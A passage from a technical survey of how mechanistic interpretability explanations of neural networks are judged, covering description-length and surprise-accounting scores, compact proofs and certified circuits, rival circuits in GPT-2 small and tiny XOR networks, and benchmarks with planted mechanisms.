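|---|---|---|---|
| One large part | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and color parts that share an earlier part | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The same, with the color part disconnected from the shared part | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

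The third version is the shortest, and it is also the clearest, because color no longer depends on anything in the animal pathway.

A shorter representation is not always easier to understand. A researcher might replace several simple linear parts with one compact nonlinear part that nobody can interpret. The paper's "parsimony criterion" therefore states that restructuring a model improves its explanation if and only if

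$$\text{bits saved on representation} \ge \text{bits added to interpretation}$$

This follows directly from the definition of the total, so it doesn't help a researcher who can't measure the right-hand side. Gauderis and colleagues prove that if the code always gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, any shortening of the representation meets the criterion. But finding such a code is most of the problem. They suggest codes that favor sparse or hierarchical structures but report no experiments.

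In their framework, a researcher who restructures the network freely and checks only that the final output matches may produce a short and accurate account of a different mechanism. Requiring every new part to match the original part it replaces keeps the explanation tied to the network.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, uses a related method that keeps the network fixed and asks why it behaves as it does. "Surprise accounting" adds up two quantities:

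$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

An explanation is surprising to the extent that it relies on details that could easily have been different. The remaining surprise is how unlikely the behavior would still seem to someone who knew those details.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

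| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss and takes 1 bit to encode. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the OR reduces this to $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE slightly, to 78%. The last observation is that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so the output is always TRUE and takes 0 bits to encode.

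The third row shows a difficulty with scoring partial explanations. The pattern of NOT gates is real and necessary for the full explanation, but it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher who judged each discovery by its immediate effect on the score might have discarded this one.

Under surprise accounting, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation if a network has memorized unrelated facts and no shorter explanation exists. This seems right, since an explanation based on a pattern in arbitrary facts would be false.

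The method also defines when an explanation is finished. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks for testing interpretability methods, defines full understanding as a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. One of its networks has 10 parameters and finds which of two numbers is smaller, with about one error in 13,000. ARC's explanation needed 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 to compare coefficients in four regions of the input space, and about 22 to establish that the coefficients nearly matched in two others. This explanation, about 40 bits in total, accounted for almost all of the network's accuracy.

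ARC judges that 40 bits "plausibly" matches the amount of optimization involved, but did not measure that amount separately. The number of bits in the weights gives an upper limit, but for a large model that limit would be far too high to be a useful target. The definition is clearer than any threshold for faithfulness, but applying it still requires judgment.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

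A guarantee about a model's accuracy can also test an explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation to prove a statement of the form

$$\text{average accuracy over all inputs} \ge b$$

They score the proof by its length, which is the computation needed to check it, and by its tightness, which is $b$ divided by the true accuracy. As with description length, there are two trivial extremes. Running the model on every possible input gives an exact answer but a very long proof. Claiming that accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation but gives no information about the model. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a high bound.

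Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. In the proposed mechanism, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to. Other routes through the model contribute almost nothing.

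They wrote 102 proof strategies, which used this explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Computing operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Use the separate routes through the model | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use how attention depends on size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Also reduce attention to a single direction | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |

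The first proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. The second uses a theorem that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original. This takes about four million times less computation. The third treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assumes that the head copies the most harmful of them. The last column shows an estimate of how many free parameters the explanation leaves to fill in by observation. Shorter proofs generally left fewer, which supports the idea that they require more understanding.

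More accurate explanations also gave better bounds. The fourth proof uses a single direction to approximate the part of attention that compares numbers. Among the 151 models, those where this approximation was more accurate generally had higher bounds, without requiring a longer proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a way to grade causal explanations produced by any method. Researchers have since applied them to networks that learn group operations. Compact proofs are appealing because a wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, since the proof would either fail or give a poor bound.

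A poor bound doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Without one mathematical trick for bounding sums, the third proof guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%, at about the same length. The model and the amount left unexplained were the same, so the difference came from the proof writers' skill. Gross and colleagues also knew that the head copies numbers but couldn't shorten that part of the proof. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the weights do the copying.

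### Small errors that add up

A proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation", because a proof in effect replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values.

The gap between worst-case and typical error grows quickly with the number of parts. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 small errors, each shifting the result by 1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, their sum will typically be about 10. A proof that can't establish their independence has to allow for a total error of 100.

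Gross and colleagues saw this happen even in their one-layer model. Simplifying the combined attention matrix introduced a small error. But simplifying each of its component matrices made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across the layers of a network. If so, an explanation could be correct about everything important and still have no compact proof.

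ARC, which funded this work, concludes that proofs are too strict to be a workable goal for large networks. Proving that something has no hidden structure is hard even in pure mathematics. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although most people would guess so. ARC proposes "heuristic explanations", which assume that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Its heuristic explanation of the largest-number model estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, and the resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs.

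A heuristic explanation can be overturned. If two parts of a network interact in a way no one has noticed, the estimate may be badly wrong. This is a serious weakness when the concern is a rare, hidden behavior, though ARC hopes a thorough search for structure would make such surprises unlikely.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues prove something different. They certify that a circuit and the full model give nearly the same output, without using any account of what the circuit computes. Their first guarantee covers every input $z$ in a region $Z$ made up of small neighborhoods around chosen examples:

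$$\|f_{\text{circuit}}(z) - f_{\text{model}}(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

The second keeps the examples fixed and covers every set of values the components outside the circuit could take when the model runs on inputs from a region. It addresses the complaint that a faithfulness score depends on which replacement values are chosen.

The first guarantee is checked by joining a copy of the circuit to the full model so that both receive the same input. A program for verifying neural networks then either proves that their outputs stay within $\delta$ of each other or fails to certify the circuit. The search starts from the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still holds.

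They tested this on small image-recognition networks of the kind used in verification competitions. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked only sampled inputs:

| Task | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, certified | Robustness of sampled circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% |
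| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% |

The certified circuits were 100% robust by construction, because the search kept only removals that passed. The more informative result is that circuits that matched the model on sampled images often failed to match it on slightly altered ones. Fixing this took only a few more components but much more computation, with the average time on CIFAR-10 rising from less than a second to about 50 minutes.

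The second guarantee gave similar results. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation had robustness of 33% to 63% when the replacement values could vary throughout the region. The certified circuits were about the same size, and smaller for handwritten digits.

Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under three conditions, adding components to a faithful circuit can't make it unfaithful. The circuit must have both guarantees, the region for replacement values must include the region for inputs, and any mixture of activations from that region must itself be one the model can produce. Under these conditions, their simple search finds a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. The third condition is hard to meet because components that read the same input usually vary together.

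These guarantees cover small changes to particular images, whereas Gross and colleagues' bound covers a model's accuracy over every possible input. The guarantees also do not test the interpretation. Both approaches are hard to scale, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

### How the choice of language changes the count

The length of a description depends on its language. The three-step algorithm would be shorter in a language with a single word for "occurring more than once". Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translation instructions, but that number can exceed the difference in length between two competing explanations.

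The number of bits assigned to each part or wire can change which decomposition is shorter in Gauderis and colleagues' animal example, though they say the particular numbers matter less than the ranking. If each part or wire took 100 bits instead of 16, the single large part would total 2,348 bits and the clearest decomposition 2,500. The ranking reverses once the number exceeds about 75 bits. Surprise accounting has the same problem. ARC counts 1 bit for noticing the final OR gate because it considers only AND and OR. If it considered all 16 possible two-input gates, the same observation would take 4 bits.

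A researcher can limit this freedom by fixing the code before comparing explanations and by checking whether reasonable changes to the code alter the ranking. Without such a check, a difference of a few percent, such as that between 1,824 and 1,744 bits, means little. The differences in the table for GPT-2 small are large enough that the ranking would stay the same under almost any choice of code.

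### Short explanations that nobody can read

Compression can make a description shorter but harder to understand, as it does with a text file. Adding a term for difficulty of interpretation to the description length addresses this in principle, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that difficulty.

ARC has largely stopped requiring explanations that people can read. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average output. For the same amount of computation, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs. The estimate also has to follow from the network's structure, not from generalizing from examples.

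ARC points out an obvious loophole in its first version of this standard. The "explanation" could state the average output, and the algorithm could repeat it. The revised version therefore requires accurate answers to a family of questions, chosen at random, so that an explanation of limited size cannot list every answer.

Such an explanation could be valuable for safety. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each probability separately with about three million runs in total. However, an algorithm could use such an explanation without any person understanding the network.

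### Whether large models have short explanations

The hope that they do rests partly on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behavior of an intelligent system. Gauderis and colleagues add a mathematical argument that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken down into simple steps, each involving only a few variables. The number of steps grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem, but it could still be in the billions. The result also concerns what a network could compute, not how a trained network does it.

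Memorized facts limit how short a complete explanation can be. An explanation of a model that has learned a million unrelated facts must contain all of them, no matter how well researchers understand the way the model retrieves them. A short and complete explanation is therefore more plausible for a single behavior than for an entire language model.

ARC's results so far are for much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that does this for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. A companion post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes extending the method to trained networks as essential for practical use. One idea is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. This distribution would amount to a compressed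 description of the weights.

The largest trained network in the AlgZoo collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out approximately what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute and used the idea to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate. But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, or use what it had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well. It would consider even an estimate as good as random sampling a major research breakthrough.

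## When different explanations pass the same test

A standard can fail by accepting a false explanation, or by accepting so many explanations that nobody can tell which one is right. Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to explanations, which are identifiable under a given test if only one explanation of a behavior can pass it.

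Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they cover the same behavior at the same level of detail, since a rough account and a detailed one can both be true. The explanations must also either describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough to search exhaustively. They ran every possible circuit by itself and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention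 accuracy.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Combinations of a circuit and an interpretation | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments with the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so the interchange test could not choose between them.

A single circuit can have many interpretations partly because an activation is a number, and a researcher must decide where 0 ends and 1 begins. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 24 interpretations of one circuit. The cutoffs they list for one of its neurons imply this pattern:

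| Inputs | Activation | Value with a cutoff of 0.151 | Value with a cutoff of 0.397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is 1 | Below 0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are 0 | Between 0.151 and 0.397 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are 1 | Above 0.397 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower cutoff, the neuron detects that the inputs are equal, and the output can reverse its value. With the higher cutoff, the neuron detects that both inputs are 1, and the output can ignore it and copy a neighboring neuron. The answer therefore comes from a different neuron in each account. XOR has only four input combinations, so there are no new ones that could show which account is right, but changing one neuron while holding the other fixed might.

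The counts also include explanations that barely differ. One of the 24 interpretations adds a gate that computes "not both, or neither". This is the same as "not both", so the gate is redundant.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction leveled off after four gates.

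Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But they made those layers as small as the ones in the XOR network, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

### Two circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. They required a circuit to work by itself, with zero ablation of every connection outside it. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing any reuse of the first one's connections:

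$$\text{total penalty} = P_{\text{errors}} + a\,P_{\text{size}} + b\,P_{\text{leftover}} + c\,P_{\text{reuse}}$$

The search looks for the circuit with the lowest total. The first three terms penalize a circuit for failing at the task, for being large, and for leaving the rest of the model able to do the task without it. The last term is new. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each requirement counts.

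For indirect object identification, this produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On the other tasks tested, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

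Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, like one input to an OR gate, the model should have kept working. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is zero-ablated.

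The circuits also appear to share a common core. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Chen and colleagues reduced them to a chain of three connections that was still 86.7% accurate. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head, then to the output.

Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of the right name. The chain carries information to the head about which tokens are present but not about where to attend, so the head probably attends to all of them about equally. It would then lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" only once. If so, the three-connection circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that the intact model does not use.

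Chen and colleagues do not consider the chain necessary. When they forbade all three connections, they found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on the whole task. But they found accurate circuits without the chain when they searched separately on sentences that introduce the repeated name first and on sentences that introduce it second.

The overlap between circuits also depends on how strict the test is. With a different search method, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Even the low-overlap circuits used many of the same heads and layers, connected in different ways.

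Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that rival circuits should exist. They treat each connection as adding a fixed amount to the logits. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable totals, two circuits must have nearly the same total:

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

Here $s$ is the number of connections chosen from $E$, $B$ is the most that one connection can add, $\delta$ is the tolerance, and $D$ is the number of logits compared across all prompts. In the simplified graph used for the proof, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 connections, so the left side is less than $2^{156}$. The right side is at least $2^D$, so the condition cannot hold for 156 or more logits. A normal dataset involves far more than that. The argument also shows only that two circuits match each other. Their match with the full model is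 an assumption.

### Different connections, same computation

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different compute different things. In their copying task, a model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They grouped tokens into four bands by frequency and searched for circuits separately in each band and in a mixture of all four.

The circuits differed almost as much between repeated searches in the same band as they did between bands. Depending on the model, the average overlap was 0.39 to 0.80 within a band and 0.37 to 0.76 between bands.

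To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the core shared by all the bands. The improvement on other bands was 81–97% as large as the improvement on the connections' own band, whereas connections specialized for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. Interchange interventions gave a similar result in the four larger models, where activations copied from another band controlled the output as reliably as activations copied from the same band.

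A method that never detected different mechanisms would have produced the same results, so Makou and colleagues also tested a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six models, a separate ablation test showed that copying and table lookup relied on different components.

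| | Overlap between circuits | Benefit of one circuit's special connections elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Copying task, different bands | 0.37 to 0.76 | 81–97% of the benefit on their own band |
| Two-rule task, different rules | 0.21 | None |

This makes the negative result on the copying task much more convincing. The result still doesn't rule out differences within a component or between token positions, because the circuits are made of whole components and combine all positions.

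The two papers' measurements do not conflict, since both found that a search can return many accurate circuits. Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ and scored them by accuracy under zero ablation, while Makou and colleagues let the circuits vary naturally and mainly used resampling. The two groups disagree about whether circuits with different connections are different mechanisms, which only Makou and colleagues tested. Their evidence suggests that searches are unstable and circuits are interchangeable, but they say it does not establish that a model contains several independent pathways. Chen and colleagues' circuits would need similar transfer and interchange tests before anyone could count them as separate mechanisms or as versions of the same one.

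### One circuit with two mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to treat several mechanisms as one. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. They also searched on each task separately, and gave every circuit 5% of the model's connections.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
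|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both tasks, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the tasks appear to use different mechanisms. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. It mostly combines the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the box circuit, and 2% are in neither.

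If one set of connections is enough for addition and another is enough for boxes, a circuit that contains the important parts of both can score well on a mix of addition and box prompts. A high score therefore doesn't show that every prompt uses the same mechanism.

Researchers would rarely combine two such different tasks by accident, but what they call a single task may also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, subject matter or complexity, for example using three people instead of two in indirect object identification. They then tested each variant's circuit on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain.

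| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret because a mechanism for a complex variant may include everything a simpler variant needs. Some of these failures were large, though. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

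Completing a repeated sequence is much like Makou and colleagues' copying task, and there every circuit transferred in both directions. Both studies therefore indicate that copying involves a shared mechanism, but this result does not extend to every task. Structural overlap again predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that did not transfer.

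Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each one, then searching for circuits. When they mixed two tasks, the method separated the tasks cleanly. Within a single task, it separated the prompts in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer, but the groups' circuits clearly specialized in different variants in only four. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It can provide some evidence that a dataset contains several mechanisms, but can't yet show that there is only one.

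### Accepting a class of equivalent explanations

One response is to stop expecting a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Researchers could likewise accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network.

This is reasonable when the rival explanations have the same implications for everything a researcher might want to do. Makou and colleagues' circuits nearly meet this condition for the copying task. The two readings of the XOR neuron do not, because they differ on which neuron to change to get a different answer.

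*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes the idea of equivalence precise. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the paper creates a sample of them by altering components outside a network's circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own altered copy than to those of the other network:

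$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

In each of $n$ rounds, the paper makes this comparison once for each network, and $s$ counts how often the altered copy is the closer match. If the networks are indistinguishable, the altered copy is closer about half the time, so $s/n$ and the congruity are both close to 1. If the altered copy is always the closer match, $s/n$ is 2 and the congruity is 0.

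The paper tested the measure on six handwritten algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its entries. Each algorithm had about 100 networks, and congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

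For indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. A researcher could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a larger one. But the method starts from a known circuit, so it depends on the same uncertain choice of components. It can show that two networks share an interpretation without identifying that interpretation.

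### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Another response is to add criteria that favor some of the surviving explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* was partly a response to two published accounts of how networks learn group operations, which seemed valid but contradicted each other. It draws on the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It considers three of them the most important for choosing between valid explanations:

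- **Simplicity** can mean having few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
- **Fruitfulness** is the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody used in forming it.
- **Being hard to vary** means that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. With $k(E)$ for the complexity of explanation $E$, it must be a local maximum of

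$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

The last criterion would eliminate the XOR interpretation with the redundant gate, since deleting the gate reduces complexity without affecting accuracy. But a function can have many local maxima, so two quite different explanations can both be hard to vary. Simplicity may not identify a single explanation either, because its three meanings can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

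The framework also values unification, the ability to connect many observations. It measures a related virtue, co-explanation, by comparing the probability of all the data together with the product of their separate probabilities:

$$\text{co-explanation} = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation gives two observations a probability of ½ each but implies that they always occur together. Their joint probability is then ½, whereas it would be ¼ if they were independent. The ratio is 2, so the explanation gets credit for connecting them. If an explanation instead predicts every observation with certainty, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. A perfect algorithm and a perfect lookup table therefore get the same score, although only the algorithm connects the cases.

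According to the paper, circuit explanations are usually accurate and falsifiable but do poorly on unification, because researchers tend to study each circuit separately. This matters because an account of a head that explains its role in several tasks has more chances to be wrong, so its success is better evidence. Explanatory virtues can also conflict. For indirect object identification, the false last-name interpretation is simpler, while the three-step algorithm is more fruitful, but only on new sentences where the two predict different outputs.

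### Requiring several tests to agree

Méloux and colleagues also suggest validating an explanation with several different tests. Their second XOR network shows how much this could help. Reading its circuits as logic gates gave 114,230 interpretations. When they instead started from the 56 possible XOR formulas of limited depth and tested them with interchange interventions, only four aligned perfectly with the network. Ruling out the others depends on restricting how researchers match neurons to variables, since unrestricted maps can align almost any algorithm with a network.

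They also suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify each omission with a causal test. This would address a weakness in Chen and colleagues' circuits, which have to work only when the rest of the network is silenced. But it would also bring back the problem of length, because an account of every part may be nearly as complicated as the network.

Additional tests are most useful when they can fail for different reasons. Ablation can show that a circuit is sufficient, transfer between variants can reveal a mixture of mechanisms, and interchange interventions can show that two circuits with different connections use the same internal states. But if all the tests use the same prompts, they may all miss the same problem, as they would with the last-name interpretation on Wang and colleagues' original dataset.

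## Models with a known, small or simplified mechanism

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so researchers can't use one to check whether a test accepts the right explanation and rejects the wrong ones. Some researchers instead study networks they should be able to explain completely, because they built in the mechanism, kept the network tiny or trained it to be simple.

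### Planted mechanisms

Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles programs written in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations correspond to things attention heads and MLP layers can do. For example, a program that outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x" can first mark whether each character is "x", which an MLP layer can do, and then average the marks over the earlier positions, which an attention head can do. The transformer's circuit is known because the transformer is built to follow the program.

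Existing methods do well on such models. Shi and colleagues' hypothesis tests accepted planted circuits. Three search algorithms found the circuit of the "x"-counting transformer once Miller and colleagues made the ablations consistent. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues perfectly recovered the circuits of two compiled models, using a search that learns which connections to keep.

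Compiled transformers, however, are unusually easy to interpret because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

They started from an existing procedure that adjusts a network's weights until the network passes interchange interventions for a chosen algorithm. The procedure never intervenes on parts outside the circuit, and this omission turned out to matter.

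Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$, and one of its three nodes is supposed to do all the work. That node outputs $3x + 2$, but the other two output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds up all three. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

| Node copied from the source | Output | Output if the circuit were the whole mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| The circuit's node | 17 | 17 |
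| The node that outputs $x$ | 9 | 5 |

Interchange interventions on the circuit's node succeed every time, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Only the last row reveals the extra nodes. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for this case. With $U$ for a part outside the circuit, $N$ for the network and $y_b$ for the correct output on base input $b$, it is

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow U(s)}(b)\big)$$

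Networks trained without the penalty reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), yet swapping parts outside their circuits often changed the answer. Those parts had little effect in networks trained with the penalty. This is direct evidence that an explanation can be incomplete even when IIA is perfect on the parts it names.

Even in these networks, components outside the planted circuit affected the output under zero ablation, whereas under mean ablation only components inside it did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. The training does let components outside the circuit contribute a constant, which only zero ablation removes.

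On 16 of the models, the search method ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns masks over components or connections. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown which was better. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. Some of these differences may be specific to the benchmark, because training left the networks with very small gradients, and both EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients.

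The benchmark also can't be used to compare different kinds of test fairly, because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they passed interchange interventions, which gives tests of that kind an advantage. The benchmark is better suited to comparing search methods, or to measuring misranked circuits as Geng and colleagues did.

### Addition on a clock

The small transformer that learned modular addition developed its mechanism during training rather than having one built in, but the model was simple enough for researchers to work out the mechanism afterwards. It uses a Fourier method, which treats each number as an angle so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations.

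Take 9 + 7 on a 12-hour clock, where the answer is 4. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270° and 7 is 210°. A network can store each angle as a sine and a cosine and combine them with a standard identity:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

Here this gives $0 \times (-0.87) - (-1)(-0.5) = -0.5$, which is the cosine of 120°, the angle of 4. The network then scores each answer $c$ by the cosine of the difference between $c$'s angle and the total, so the score is highest when the difference is zero.

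With one frequency, the neighboring hours score almost as well as the right one. Repeating the calculation at another frequency, such as five times the angle, separates them:

| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No other candidate has a positive total, so the right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

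This account predicts that ablating a frequency the network uses would shrink the right answer's lead, while ablating unused frequencies would do no harm. The vaguer claim that certain neurons "do the addition" predicts neither result. The account also held up well under causal scrubbing.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Clock addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way of undoing each one. The ways of shuffling five cards form another group, in which the order of two shuffles can change the result, so the network has to learn something more general than adding angles.

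Chughtai and colleagues explained such networks with representation theory, which replaces each element $g$ with a matrix $\rho(g)$ such that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network can then score a candidate answer $c$ to the product of $a$ and $b$ by

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is right, the three matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest trace available. For the clock, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the cosine in the previous example.

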